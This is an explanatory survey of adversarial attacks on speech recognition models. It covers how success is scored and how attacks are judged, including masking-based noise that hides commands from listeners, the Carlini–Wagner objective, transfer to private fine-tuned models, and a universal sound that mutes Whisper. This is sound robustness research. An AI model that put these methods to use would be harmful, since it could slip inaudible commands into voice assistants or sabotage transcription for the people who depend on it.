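Olivier and Raj (2022), in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, rearrange the SNR formula to get the largest permitted l2 norm of the noise, ‖x‖₂ / 10^(SNR/20). An SNR limit is therefore an l2 limit that scales with the norm of the recording. As a rough guide, they suggest that noise doesn't disturb comprehension at an SNR of 20 dB and that people can't hear it at 30 to 40 dB, though they warn that hearing doesn't follow lp norms closely.

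One reason is that SNR ignores when the noise occurs. Suppose a clip has one second of speech with an average strength of 100 and a one-second pause with a strength of 1. An attacker then adds steady noise with a strength of 3.

| Part of the clip | Recording | Noise | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 100 | 3 | 30.5 dB |
| Pause | 1 | 3 | −9.5 dB |
| Whole clip | √(100² + 1²) | √(3² + 3²) | 27.4 dB |

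Speech may completely mask noise added to a recording, but in pauses the noise is three times as strong as the original sound. *TransferBreaker* (2026) reports this effect in about four hours of Polish speech with steady noise at 27 dB. The words remained clear, but listeners might faintly hear a hiss between them.

An attacker can also put all the permitted noise into one short burst. In a ten-second recording of constant loudness, a 20 dB limit permits a tenth of a second of noise as loud as the speech. Averaging the SNR over short segments reduces these problems, but *Dompteur* (2021) treats even that average as only a rough guide to what people hear and adds a listening test.

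SNR can also make a harmless change look large. Delaying a steady 1,000 Hz tone by half a millisecond turns every peak into a trough. The two recordings sound the same, but the difference between them has twice the norm of the original, which gives an SNR of −6 dB.

### Masking

A loud sound can make a quieter one inaudible, an effect called masking. In frequency masking, the two sounds occur together at similar frequencies. For instance, a loud tone at 1,000 Hz can hide a faint one at 990 Hz. In temporal masking, the quieter sound comes just before or after the loud one. Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, model temporal masking as fading out within 100 milliseconds after a loud sound and within 20 milliseconds before it.

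MP3 compression uses masking to decide which details of a recording it can discard. An attacker can use the same calculation to decide where to add noise:

1. Cut the recording into short overlapping windows and measure the power at each frequency in each one. Qin and colleagues used windows of 128 milliseconds that started 32 milliseconds apart.
2. Find the peaks that are loud enough to hide other sounds, and estimate how far each one raises the faintest audible level at nearby frequencies.
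3. Combine these estimates with the threshold of hearing in silence, which is lowest between about 2,000 and 5,000 Hz.

The result is a masking threshold for every window and frequency. It is high around the strongest frequencies of a loud vowel, and during a long pause it falls towards the quietest level a person can hear in silence.

Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, used the thresholds to scale the gradient. At each step, the attack makes large changes where the noise is far below the threshold and none where it has reached the allowed level. A margin λ lets the noise exceed the threshold, which makes the attack easier. A λ of 20 dB permits noise with ten times the threshold's amplitude. Even with λ at zero, some noise exceeded the thresholds, partly because a change at one frequency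 also affects neighbouring frequencies.

Qin and colleagues instead added a penalty to the loss. For each window, the penalty is the average over all frequencies of

max(noise level − masking threshold, 0).

If the noise is 6 dB above the threshold at one of four frequencies and below it at the other three, the penalty is 6/4 = 1.5. The attack first finds a small change that produces the chosen transcript, using an l∞ limit. It then drops that limit and reduces the penalty. The penalty gets more weight while the attack keeps working and less when it fails. Because the penalty discourages audible noise without forbidding it, the perturbation set has no firm boundary.

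After each PGD step, Schwarzer and colleagues reduce the noise at any frequency where it exceeds the calculated audibility threshold, and leave its phase, or timing, unchanged. Noise 6 dB above the threshold, for example, is reduced to half its amplitude. The result isn't always the nearest permitted recording, but it is always within the limit, so different attacks could share this perturbation set as image attacks share an l∞ limit. Listeners in earlier studies could still hear noise at the calculated thresholds, so Schwarzer and colleagues also lowered every threshold by 12 dB, to about a quarter of the amplitude. They attacked denoisers, which remove background noise from speech, but the limit doesn't depend on the model under attack.

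### What listeners notice

Qin and colleagues ran three listening tests to compare masked noise with the unmasked noise of Carlini and Wagner's earlier attack. They recruited 80 people online and excluded three who failed questions with obvious answers. Each person took one test of 20 tasks, using headphones and replaying clips as often as they liked.

| Question | Comparison figure | Unmasked noise | Masked noise |
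|---|---|---|---|
| Does this clip contain any noise? (yes) | 19% for original clips | 66% | 23% |
| Which of these two clips is the original? (correct) | 50% for guessing | 82% | 66% |
| Are these two clips identical? (yes) | 85% for identical clips | 24% | 76% |

When people heard one clip at a time, the difference between recordings with masked noise and the originals was not statistically significant, but people often noticed the change when they could compare the two directly. The single-clip test is closer to most real attacks, because the victim rarely has the original. Tests that allow direct comparison are better for checking a claim that nobody can hear the noise.

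Schönherr and colleagues tested comprehension and sound quality separately. In a soundproof chamber, 22 listeners each transcribed 21 clips, including nine originals and nine altered recordings. Their word error rate was 12.59% for the originals and 12.61% for the altered versions. The listeners were not native English speakers and the sentences came from the *Wall Street Journal*, which helps explain why both rates were high. Nobody made out the hidden commands. The altered recordings were therefore valid by the strictest available test, since listeners transcribed the spoken words with almost the same accuracy in both versions.

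Another 30 people compared altered recordings of speech, music and birdsong with the originals and rated them on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers excluded three people whose ratings failed a reliability check. Listeners rated recordings significantly higher when the added noise was made with masking thresholds than when it was made without them, but usually lower than the original. Altered versions of a birdsong recording scored best, often above 80. An attacker who can choose the recording can therefore hide more noise than one who has to alter a particular person's speech.

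Schwarzer and colleagues used listeners with more expertise and stricter thresholds, 16 dB below the calculated ones. Fifteen audio and multimedia researchers tried to tell altered clips from unaltered ones in 12 pairs. They were right 59% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The difference was not statistically significant, but a study this small could easily miss a real difference. Schwarzer and colleagues acknowledge that a less cautious statistical test might have found it significant. Scores also varied widely between participants and between clips.

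Attackers don't always need inaudible noise. *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024) asked people to classify its altered clips, played through a loudspeaker. Of their answers, 13.16% were "normal audio", 71.58% were "noisy audio" and 15.26% were "audio with background speech". Even after a second hearing, listeners recognised only 3.68% of the hidden commands. Most of these changes would count as small if the attacker only needs a voice assistant to obey a command that people nearby don't understand, but most would not if the recording has to sound untouched.

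### Comparing the measures

SNR and perceived quality can move in opposite directions. Szurley and Kolter (2019), in *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks*, attacked 100 recordings with and without a masking penalty and made DeepSpeech output "open the door" every time. They measured quality with PESQ, an automatic comparison of an altered recording with its original that gives a score of at most 4.5.

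| Attack | SNR | Noise as a share of the recording's norm | PESQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without masking | 27.9 dB | 4.0% | 3.3 |
| With masking | 24.1 dB | 6.2% | 4.0 |

The masked noise was stronger but had the better quality score. Without the penalty, the noise spread almost evenly across all frequencies, which kept its total strength low but left much of it unmasked. The penalty concentrated the noise at frequencies where the speech could mask it. A 25 dB limit would typically accept the recordings with the worse scores and reject those with the better ones.

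Schönherr and colleagues' results show a similar mismatch between SNR and listeners' ratings. Their attack averaged an SNR of 21.76 dB with a λ of 20 and 19.38 dB with a λ of zero. Listeners still rated the zero setting slightly higher, but the difference was not significant.

SNR remains useful for comparing different amounts of the same kind of noise. In *Parrot-Trained Adversarial Examples* (2023), human ratings of speech with added noise improved steadily as a ratio equivalent to SNR rose. But SNR is a poor way to compare an attack that adds steady hiss with one that hides its noise under the loudest syllables.

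PESQ is better suited to comparing those attacks, but it doesn't replace listeners, as Szurley and Kolter hoped it would. It reduces a whole recording to one number, and it measures sound quality rather than whether people write down the right words. *TransferBreaker*'s recordings scored only 3.0 on PESQ, mainly because of hiss in the pauses, but scored 0.97 out of 1 on an automatic measure of intelligibility.

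Other scores come from neural networks that predict how people would rate a recording. *On the robustness of non-intrusive speech quality model by adversarial examples* (2022) showed that small perturbations could change one such network's ratings. Schwarzer and colleagues found that an attack trained to minimise a neural network's estimate of intelligibility learned to fool the network instead of making the speech unintelligible. An attack should therefore not optimise the quality score that the tester later uses to judge it.

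Of these measures, masking thresholds are the most practical limit during a search, because an attack can compute them once for each recording and enforce them at every step. Human ratings are the best check on a sample of the finished recordings, provided that listeners also judge unaltered clips. In Qin and colleagues' first study, listeners heard noise in 19% of the original clips. In a later study that included much noisier recordings, they heard it in only 6% of the originals. If listeners heard noise in 20% of altered clips, that would be close to the rate for unaltered clips in the first study but well above it in the later one.

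### Changes that are not quiet noise

All the attacks so far add noise to a file and send it straight to the model. Other attacks change a recording in different ways, under different threat models:

| Change | Attacker's goal | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Masked noise in a file | A chosen transcript | White-box |
| Removal of weak frequencies | Any wrong transcript | Black-box, with few queries |
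| Noise that survives playback in a room | Usually a chosen transcript | White-box, often without knowing the exact room |
| Altered speech features | Any wrong transcript | White-box on a substitute model, none on the target |

The Kenansville attack removes sound instead of adding it. Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues designed it for a dissident who wants to defeat automatic transcription of phone calls (*Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"*, 2019). The dissident doesn't know which model the government uses and can send it few queries or none. Any wrong transcript will do, but the person on the other end has to understand the call.

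The attack splits a recording into its component frequencies, deletes those weaker than a chosen cut-off and rebuilds the sound from the rest. It raises the cut-off if the transcript is still correct and lowers it if the transcript is wrong, to find the smallest change that causes an error. This takes at most 15 queries per word. The idea is that people barely notice the weakest components, while speech recognition models have learned to rely on them.

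SNR can measure this change because the deleted sound is the difference between the two recordings. Energy is proportional to the square of the norm, so deleting components with 1% of the recording's energy gives an SNR of 20 dB. Masking thresholds are less suitable because they estimate whether people can hear an added sound, not whether they would notice that a sound had been removed.

Abdullah and colleagues tested comprehension by phoning 61 people and asking them to transcribe a conversation of about a minute. Average accuracy was 98% for the unaltered parts and 90% for the altered ones. The researchers concluded that the attack did not hinder comprehension, because the p-value of 0.024 was above the strict threshold of 0.01 they set beforehand. The difference would be significant at the common threshold of 0.05, and a drop of eight points is hardly evidence of no effect. The study shows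 that most people could follow the altered speech, but the researchers didn't ask whether listeners noticed anything odd.

The size of the change also depends on the recordings. On clean LibriSpeech audio, Olivier and Raj found that Kenansville had little effect above 20 dB and that people could easily hear the changes below that level. They suggest the attack works better on poor-quality recordings, such as many phone calls.

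### Rooms and loudspeakers

When a loudspeaker plays an altered recording, the room adds echoes before the sound reaches the microphone. Researchers simulate this with a room impulse response, which is the pattern of echoes that a single click would produce at the microphone. Applying it to a recording gives roughly what the microphone would pick up in that room.

Echoes can stop carefully placed noise from fooling a model. Qin and colleagues' masked noise produced the chosen transcript every time when they fed the recording directly to the model, but never in their simulated rooms. To make the noise survive echoes, they had to allow a larger set of changes to the recording. They optimised the noise over 1,000 random rooms and tested it in 100 others. About half the attacks worked, but the noise was much easier to hear. In single clips, 83% of listeners noticed it, and in direct comparisons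 89% correctly picked the original.

Schwarzer and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the room. Even then, the projection is harder because the threshold applies to the noise after the room has added echoes, and no simple formula gives the noise the attacker should play. They had to raise their thresholds from 12 dB below the calculated ones to 6 dB below, which left a slight crackle in the speech.

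Playing a recording aloud also adds distortion from the loudspeaker, the microphone, automatic volume control and audio compression. Szurley and Kolter used a loudspeaker and microphone, but in an anechoic chamber, which absorbs echoes. When they played the speech and the noise through separate loudspeakers, three of four trials produced exactly the chosen phrase. These few trials in a room without echoes show that the attack is possible, but they can't establish how often it would work in a living room.

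### Altering speech features

In June 2026 Liao and colleagues introduced an attack that doesn't limit the change to the waveform at all. An encoder called WavLM turns each short stretch of speech into a list of numbers, or features, that describe how it sounds. The attack changes the features slightly, and a vocoder, a neural network that generates sound from features, builds a new recording. If E is the encoder and V the vocoder, the perturbation set contains every recording

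V(E(x) + δ) with ‖δ‖ / ‖E(x)‖ ≤ 0.1.

For example, a recording whose features have a norm of 200 allows a change with a norm of up to 20. The limit applies to the features, and a small change to them can alter every sample in the waveform. The vocoder generates a new waveform whose peaks may not line up with the original's, so SNR can be misleading for the same reason as with the delayed tone.

The attacker uses the gradients of Whisper-small and hopes that the recording also fools another model. One penalty discourages features that change abruptly from one moment to the next, and another discourages unusual amounts of sound above 6,000 Hz. Neither penalty guarantees that the words stay the same, so listeners have to confirm that the attack is valid.

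Ten volunteers compared altered clips with the originals and judged 86% of them indistinguishable. When they heard clips alone, they noticed no distortion in 92%. They transcribed the altered speech with a word error rate of 5.47%, which is good evidence that the words were still intelligible. The 86% result is harder to interpret without a figure for pairs of identical clips, because Qin and colleagues' listeners called such pairs identical only 85% of the time.

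Liao and colleagues also played 100 altered sentences through a loudspeaker and recorded them with smartphones. The model's word error rate was 78.23%, compared with 7.45% for the original sentences after the same playback, so the equipment and the room were not the main cause of the errors. But the test used only three speakers and one indoor setting, so it doesn't show how well the attack would work at greater distances or with background noise.

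Liao and colleagues couldn't use the same norm for every attack when they compared theirs with PGD and other waveform attacks. They tried several strengths for each attack, discarded any setting that scored below 2.5 on one of three automatic quality predictors, and kept the remaining setting that caused the most errors on the substitute model. The original recordings scored between 3.07 and 3.76 on these predictors, so the rule allowed a clear loss of quality. Each attack also had its own perturbation set, so the error rates don't show which search is better, as with TextFooler and GeneticAttack.

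## How attacks search for audio changes and how success is scored

An attack on speech recognition can use PGD almost unchanged. Most of the difficulty comes from the model's output, which is a sentence instead of one of a few classes. *Watch What You Pretrain For* (Olivier, Abdullah and Raj, 2022) counts about 10²⁶ possible sequences of just five English words. An attack therefore needs a loss for whole transcripts, and a tester needs a rule for how wrong a transcript must be for the attack to count as a success.

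### From the transcript back to the waveform

Carlini and Wagner's *Audio Adversarial Examples* attacks DeepSpeech, a model that splits a recording into 50 frames per second and summarizes the frequencies in each. A recurrent neural network, which carries information from one frame to the next, then assigns each frame a probability for every letter, for a space and for a "blank" that stands for no letter.

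The training data doesn't show which frame belongs to which letter. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) solves this by adding up the probabilities of all the alignments that give the same text. To turn a sequence of frame labels into text, it merges repeated labels and then deletes the blanks. With three frames and "_" for the blank, five sequences give the word "at": aat, att, a_t, _at and at_. Suppose the network gives these probabilities:

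| | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| t | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| blank | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The sequence a_t has a probability of 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.168, and the probabilities of all five sequences add up to 0.519. The CTC loss for "at" is −log 0.519, or about 0.66. The number of alignments grows exponentially with the length of the recording, but a standard algorithm computes the sum without listing them.

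Every stage from the sound samples to the loss is a smooth calculation, so the attacker can use the chain rule, working backwards, to get one number per sample that measures how the loss changes with that sample. The chain rule combines how the loss changes with each letter probability, how those probabilities change with the frequencies, and how the frequencies change with each sample. Earlier researchers had found it hard to optimise through the frequency conversion, but Carlini and Wagner differentiated through it along with the rest of the model.

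Some processing steps, such as MP3 compression, have no useful gradient. Carlini and Wagner made their noise survive MP3 compression by calculating the gradient as if compression left the recording unchanged. Individual updates to the noise were probably wrong, but on average they went in a useful direction. The attack worked, with noise about 15 dB louder than when it didn't have to survive compression.

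A single large step, as in the fast gradient sign method, could cause transcription errors but could not produce a chosen phrase. The loss fell quickly at first and then levelled off. Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples for images by arguing that the loss changes in nearly a straight line. For speech, this doesn't hold far enough from the original recording for one step to reach the chosen phrase, so targeted attacks need many small steps.

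### The Carlini and Wagner objective

To make the model write a target phrase t, Carlini and Wagner look for the noise δ that minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · (CTC loss of x + δ for the phrase t), subject to dB(δ) − dB(x) ≤ τ.

The constant c sets how much weight the attack gives to producing the phrase relative to keeping the noise quiet. Here dB is 20 times the base-10 logarithm of the largest sample, so τ limits the noise's peak relative to the recording's peak. SNR uses their l2 norms instead. If the recording peaks at 10,000, a τ of −20 dB allows noise that peaks at 1,000, and −30 dB allows about 316.

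Minimising the peak directly tends to make the search oscillate. The attack instead tightens the limit in stages:

1. It starts with a τ high enough to make the phrase easy to produce.
2. Once it has noise that works, it lowers τ and continues from there.
3. It repeats this until it can no longer find noise that works.

Carlini and Wagner attacked 100 recordings with ten target phrases each and got the exact phrase transcribed every time. The noise averaged −31 dB relative to the recording, which means its peak was about 2.8% as high. Each attack took about an hour on one graphics processor.

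The amount of noise needed depended on the target transcription. Each extra character added about 0.1 dB, and phrases at the maximum rate of 50 characters per second needed −18 dB on average. Making DeepSpeech output no text took less than −45 dB. Two targeted attacks are therefore comparable only if they aim for similar phrases.

CTC loss also wastes effort. If the target is "ABCD" and the model already writes "ABCX", the loss still rewards making the "A" more certain, although only the "X" has to change. Carlini and Wagner's second version fixes the alignment that the first attack found and uses a loss for each frame of

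max(highest probability of any other character − probability of the target character, 0).

The new loss for each frame is zero once the target character has the highest score. Each frame also has its own weight, so that one difficult letter doesn't require extra noise throughout the audio. The average noise fell to −38 dB.

The quieter attack works reliably only against greedy decoding, which takes the most likely label in each frame. A beam-search decoder compares several alignments before choosing a text, and its output was often close to the target phrase but didn't match it. The decoder is therefore part of the model under test. A tester who switches decoders after the attack may record a failure that a new search for audio changes, run against the new decoder, would avoid.

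The objective is still in use. *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* (2026) describes it, with an l∞ limit, among the attacks on current speech recognition models.

### Models that write one token at a time

Whisper's encoder processes the recording, and its decoder writes the transcript token by token, with no fixed link between frames and letters. Each prediction depends on the recording and the tokens already written. *TransferBreaker* notes that Whisper chooses each token from more than 50,000.

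Picking the most likely token is a discrete step with no gradient, so attacks instead give the decoder the correct transcript up to each point and measure how much probability it assigns to the next correct token. *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (2026) uses this "teacher-forced" cross-entropy for Whisper and CTC loss for wav2vec 2.0, another widely used model.

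The teacher-forced loss is only a substitute for the error rate. Suppose the speaker says "close the window" and the attack makes Whisper write "clothes" instead of "close". Whisper then continues from "clothes", but the loss for the second word is calculated as if Whisper had written "close". The loss therefore doesn't measure whether the first mistake leads to more errors in the rest of the sentence.

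### Scoring a transcript

Word error rate (WER) can measure both kinds of success, depending on the reference text. An untargeted attack aims for a high WER against the words the person spoke, while a targeted attack aims for a low WER against the attacker's phrase. Suppose the speaker says "please close the kitchen window" and the attacker wants "open the front door now". If the model outputs the attacker's phrase exactly, the WER is 0% against that phrase and 100% against the spoken words, since changing one into the other takes five word edits and the reference has five words.

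| Model's output | WER against the true text | WER against the attacker's text |
|---|---|---|
| please close the kitten window | 1/5 = 20% | 5/5 = 100% |
| open the front door | 4/5 = 80% | 1/5 = 20% |
| open the front door now | 5/5 = 100% | 0/5 = 0% |
| (nothing) | 5/5 = 100% | 5/5 = 100% |
| we should all go there before it gets dark | 9/5 = 180% | 9/5 = 180% |

In the second row, "the" matches the true text, so turning the output into that text takes three substitutions and one insertion. The last row exceeds 100% because none of the output's nine words is right, and correcting it takes five substitutions and four deletions.

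A low word error rate (WER) against the attacker's text usually means a high one against the true text, but the reverse doesn't hold. Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*, therefore report both, along with the WER on unaltered recordings. Their targeted attack on a version of DeepSpeech gave a WER of 5.1% against the attacker's text and 102.4% against the true text. When they added a defence that rebuilt each recording with a vocoder, the WER against the attacker's text rose to 101.8%, so the attacker's phrase was gone, but the WER against the true text was still 48.0%. If they had counted only targeted successes, the defence would have looked completely successful, even though the transcripts still had about one error for every two words spoken.

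Averages can also mislead because a few long outputs can dominate them. One model in the same study reached a WER of 485.7% under very loud noise. Olivier and colleagues cap the untargeted score at 100% and define the targeted score as 1 minus the WER against the attacker's text, or zero if the result is negative. By this measure, the output "open the front door" scores 80%, while Carlini and Wagner's exact-match rule would count it as a failure.

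There are also two ways to average WER across recordings. Suppose a model makes two errors in a 20-word recording and five in a 5-word recording. Pooling the words gives a WER of 7/25 = 28%, while averaging the two recordings' rates gives (10% + 100%)/2 = 55%. For one attack, *Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) reports 35.6% by the first method and 49.6% by the second. The paper also plots the share of recordings whose WER exceeds each possible threshold, which avoids choosing a single cut-off for success.

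### Seven models under several attacks

In 2022 Olivier and Raj compared attacks on seven models, all trained on LibriSpeech. Two were encoder-decoder models, one using LSTMs (a type of recurrent network) and the other using transformers (the design behind most current language models). Two more used only the encoders from those models, with CTC decoding. The other three were versions of wav2vec 2.0, which is first trained to predict hidden parts of unlabelled speech recordings (self-supervised pretraining) and then trained to transcribe.

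The researchers ran Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack and a genetic search on 100 recordings. For each recording, they used whichever of three target sentences was closest in length to the true text. The genetic search could add noise at an average SNR of 20 dB.

| Model | WER, unaltered | Targeted attack: success rate | Targeted attack: SNR | WER under genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM encoder-decoder | 5.02% | 66% | 14 dB | 25.49% |
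| LSTM encoder, CTC | 6.15% | 91% | 23 dB | 24.27% |
| Transformer encoder-decoder | 4.11% | 100% | 37 dB | 21.6% |
| Transformer encoder, CTC | 5.88% | 100% | 40 dB | 20.63% |
| wav2vec 2.0, 100 hours of transcripts | 6.27% | 100% | 35 dB | 13.19% |
| wav2vec 2.0, 960 hours | 3.53% | 100% | 35 dB | 16.63% |
| wav2vec 2.0 large, 960 hours | 2.85% | 100% | 32 dB | 11.08% |

The targeted attack succeeded on every recording for five of the models, with noise quiet enough that listeners might not hear it. It succeeded less often on the LSTM models, even with louder noise. An SNR of 14 dB means noise with 20% of the recording's norm, well above the level that Olivier and Raj consider harmless to comprehension.

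The LSTM models were more robust than the transformers under the targeted attack, but PGD reversed that ranking, causing more errors in the LSTMs at equal noise levels. The choice of attack would therefore have determined which models a tester called more robust. Olivier and Raj could not explain the reversal. Part of it may come from the attacks' goals or the amount of computation rather than their search methods, since PGD was untargeted and ran for 100 iterations, while the targeted attack ran for 5,000.

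With both attacks, the encoder-decoder models were harder to fool than their encoders alone. Olivier and Raj suspected that the extra layers made the gradients less useful, a form of gradient masking. Carlini and Wagner's attack still succeeded every time on the transformer encoder-decoder, so PGD's difficulty with that model was not evidence of true robustness.

The genetic search uses no gradients. Its developers had tested it on single spoken commands with ten possible labels. Olivier and Raj gave up on making it produce whole target sentences and used it only to cause transcription errors. They report that it added 8 to 20 points of WER, though the figures in the table give 7 to 20. Genetic search is competitive on text because each word has a short list of substitutes, but a recording has thousands of samples to adjust. An attack this weak is a poor check for gradient masking, which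 Square Attack is used to detect in image models.

### Why targeted attacks rarely transfer

An attack transfers if noise made on one model, the surrogate, also fools another. Transfer is the natural route for an attacker who can't see the target model's weights. Olivier and Raj tested several pairs, with an SNR limit of 25 dB for PGD:

| Surrogate → target | PGD: WER against the true text | Targeted attack: WER against the attacker's text |
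|---|---|---|
| Transformer CTC → LSTM encoder-decoder | 14.13% | 95.83% |
| LSTM CTC → transformer encoder-decoder | 34.28% | 108% |
| LSTM CTC → LSTM encoder-decoder, same encoder | 121% | 85.8% |
| wav2vec 2.0, 960 hours → 100 hours | 80.01% | 48.15% |
| wav2vec 2.0, 100 hours → 960 hours | 84.38% | 61.11% |
| wav2vec 2.0 large → 960 hours | 37.46% | 62.65% |

Targeted attacks barely transferred between models without self-supervised pretraining, even models that shared an encoder. When attacks were transferred between versions of wav2vec 2.0, the target model often transcribed much of the attacker's sentence.

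In *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues investigated why attacks failed to transfer between models. None of their changes to DeepSpeech raised its transfer rate above 0%, so they built a much smaller model that recognised the spoken numbers one to nine. They trained five copies with identical settings, attacked each one and tested the resulting audio on the other four. They then repeated the test, changing one part of the design at a time.

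| Change | Targeted attacks that transferred |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Images of handwritten digits instead of speech | 19% |
| Learned layers instead of fixed frequency features | 60% |
| No recurrent network | 88% |
| One label for the whole recording | 99% |
| Larger vocabulary | 19% |
| Longer sequences of words | 4% |

The type of output affected transfer the most. When the model gave one label per recording, as an image classifier does, nearly every attack transferred. Transfer is harder when the model outputs a sequence, because every part has to transfer. If each of ten letters had an independent 80% chance of transferring, the whole phrase would transfer 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the time.

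Olivier and colleagues tested the same idea by making image attacks more demanding and speech attacks less demanding. When the image attacks had to produce the model's top several answers in a specified order, transfer fell from over 30% to about 10%, while success on the surrogate stayed above 95%. The speech attacks only had to add the word "But" to the start of the correct transcript, and they transferred 18% of the time, compared with 0% in earlier work on full target sentences.

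Targeted attacks on full sentences also transferred better to models with self-supervised pretraining. One attack used wav2vec 2.0 and a similar model, HuBERT, together as surrogates to make 85 targeted examples at an SNR of about 30 dB. The word-level targeted score was between 50% and 81% on six other models pretrained on the same kind of audiobook data. It was about 20% on two models pretrained partly or entirely on other data, and 6% to 8% on four models with no self-supervised pretraining. These scores measure how much of the attacker's text appeared, so 50% doesn't mean that half the attacks produced the exact sentence.

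Their explanation is that learning to transcribe requires only some of the patterns in speech, so two models can learn different ones. Learning to predict the sound itself requires many more, so two models share more patterns that an attack can exploit. This is a hypothesis, and they did not measure the overlap directly.

The attack that transfers best is not the strongest on the surrogate. Olivier and colleagues kept dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network, switched on during the search. Without dropout, the attack worked faster on the surrogate but no longer transferred.

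### Transfer to current models

Many organisations take a public speech model, train it further on their own data and keep the result private. *TransferBreaker*, from October 2026, shows that keeping the model private gives little protection. It generated untargeted noise using four public models, including two versions of Whisper, then applied the noise to private versions trained for Polish, Portuguese or Arabic, without querying them. The average WER rose from 16.4% to 92.6% at an SNR of 27 dB, and the attack still transferred after up to 1,000 hours of further training.

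An attack can also target the encoder instead of the transcript. Olivier and Raj did this in 2022 by altering a recording so that wav2vec 2.0's internal representation of it moved away from that of the original. At 20 dB, the WER rose to 82.28% and 96.36% on two models built from that encoder, but stayed below 24% on all the other models.

Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, extended the idea to several encoders at once. Their attack lowers the similarity between representations of the original and altered audio in HuBERT, Whisper and a third encoder, and in a standard set of frequency features. They add a masking penalty to keep the noise quiet. They report strong transfer to models outside that group, including Qwen3-ASR and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini-transcribe.

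They also tested why the attack transfers. They extracted the direction that the different encoders' gradients shared most. Noise along that direction alone gave HuBERT a WER of 155%, compared with 192% for the full attack and 26% for the noise left after removing the shared part. When they shifted the finished noise in time so that it no longer lined up with the speech, the WER was only 13.92%, close to the 9.83% for random noise of equal energy. HuBERT was one of the attacked encoders, and the test of the shared direction used only 30 recordings, so these results explain the mechanism better than they predict success on an unknown model.

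### One sound for every recording

All the attacks so far compute new noise for each recording. A universal perturbation is a single sound that works on many recordings, including ones the attacker has never heard. In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) found a 0.64-second sound that, when played before speech, makes Whisper output an empty transcript. Whisper ends every transcript with a special marker, so they searched for a sound that makes the model predict this marker first, on average over a set of training recordings.

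The attack used a separate sound for each of eight Whisper models. On new recordings, between 97.8% and 99.7% of transcripts were empty, and the average transcript length fell from nearly 18 words to less than one. A random sound of the same length had no effect. The recordings that still produced text were mostly long, and their transcripts were missing many words.

Counting empty transcripts gives a stricter score than WER, since a wrong but complete transcript would also have a WER near 100%. SNR fits this attack poorly because the added sound comes before the speech, not over it. Raina and colleagues limited the sound's length and peak amplitude, and they expect it to sound like static.

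*Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025) followed up by trying to make the attack less noticeable and found that a low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies, could be an effective defence.

Adversarial noise made for one recording can control what Whisper transcribes, as well as silence it. *There is more than one kind of robustness* (2022) made the model output chosen sentences at an SNR of 35 to 45 dB, even though Whisper copes well with random noise.

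### Predicting the speaker's next words

An attacker who wants to disrupt live speech can't optimise noise for words that nobody has said yet. In June 2026 Xie and colleagues tried to predict those words with a language model. Their system transcribes the first one to four seconds of speech and prompts Llama 3 to continue the text. A neural network then uses the sound and the predicted text to generate three seconds of noise at an SNR of 20 dB.

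In the best result, the attack raised wav2vec 2.0's word error rate (WER) from 2.05% to 35.63%. The same network without text reached 15.15%, a universal perturbation 17.37%, and an earlier live attack 12.23%. The 35.63% result depends on the noise being ready instantly, but the system needs about 0.6 seconds. Averaged over the four listening times, using text added 12 percentage points to the WER with no delay, about 2 with a half-second delay, and about 3 with a one-second delay.

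Two comparisons also cast doubt on prediction as the explanation for the gain. Replacing the forecast with the model's own transcript of the coming words weakened the attack in most settings, and in the best setting WER fell from 35.63% to 23.53%. PGD reached only 17.01%, even though it had the entire recording and the correct transcript. Both attacks had the same noise limit, so the stronger result shows that PGD failed to find more damaging noise within that limit, although Xie and colleagues treat it as a ceiling for gradient attacks. A tester relying on this PGD run would have underestimated the possible WER by about half.

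The noise transferred to HuBERT, whose word error rate reached as high as 19%, but Whisper-small's error rate stayed within about 1.5 percentage points of the 4% rate for unaltered speech. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the differences between CTC and encoder-decoder models.

### Six attacks on Whisper

Liao and colleagues did transfer noise from Whisper to other types of model. Speech features they altered using Whisper-small gave a word error rate (WER) of 39.80% on HuBERT and 42.12% on wav2vec 2.0, as well as 52.96% on Whisper-large. Whether an attack transfers therefore depends on the kind of change as well as the type of model.

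They compared six attacks on Whisper-small, then sent the same recordings to versions with defences. One defence was adversarial training and another was a low-pass filter. The table gives the WER against the true text on English recordings:

| Attack | No defence | Adversarial training | Low-pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.75% | 5.72% | 6.45% |
| PGD | 61.06% | 8.69% | 16.28% |
| PGD-style attack with momentum | 77.65% | 16.20% | 39.24% |
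| Momentum plus smoothed gradients | 78.84% | 30.29% | 42.04% |
| Universal muting sound | 99.52% | 6.11% | 7.52% |
| SlothSpeech, a denial-of-service attack | 39.50% | 9.38% | 14.88% |
| Altered speech features | 75.43% | 71.26% | 68.39% |

The muting sound was the strongest attack on undefended Whisper but the weakest on both defended models, where it had almost no effect. A tester who used only the strongest attack on undefended Whisper would have concluded that either defence had solved the problem.

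The defended models may be weaker than even the last row suggests. Liao and colleagues generated every attack on the undefended Whisper-small, so the results for the defences measure how well those attacks transfer. A white-box attacker would rerun the search on the defended model and include the filter in the gradient calculation.

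## What a failed attack does and does not show

An attack can fail to find an adversarial example because the model is robust on that input, the search is too weak, the model's gradients are useless to the attack, or the perturbation set leaves out the edits that would have worked. Several of these reasons can apply at once, and each has its own test.

| Explanation | How to test it |
|---|---|
| The model is robust on this input | Try every permitted version, or prove that none of them changes the answer |
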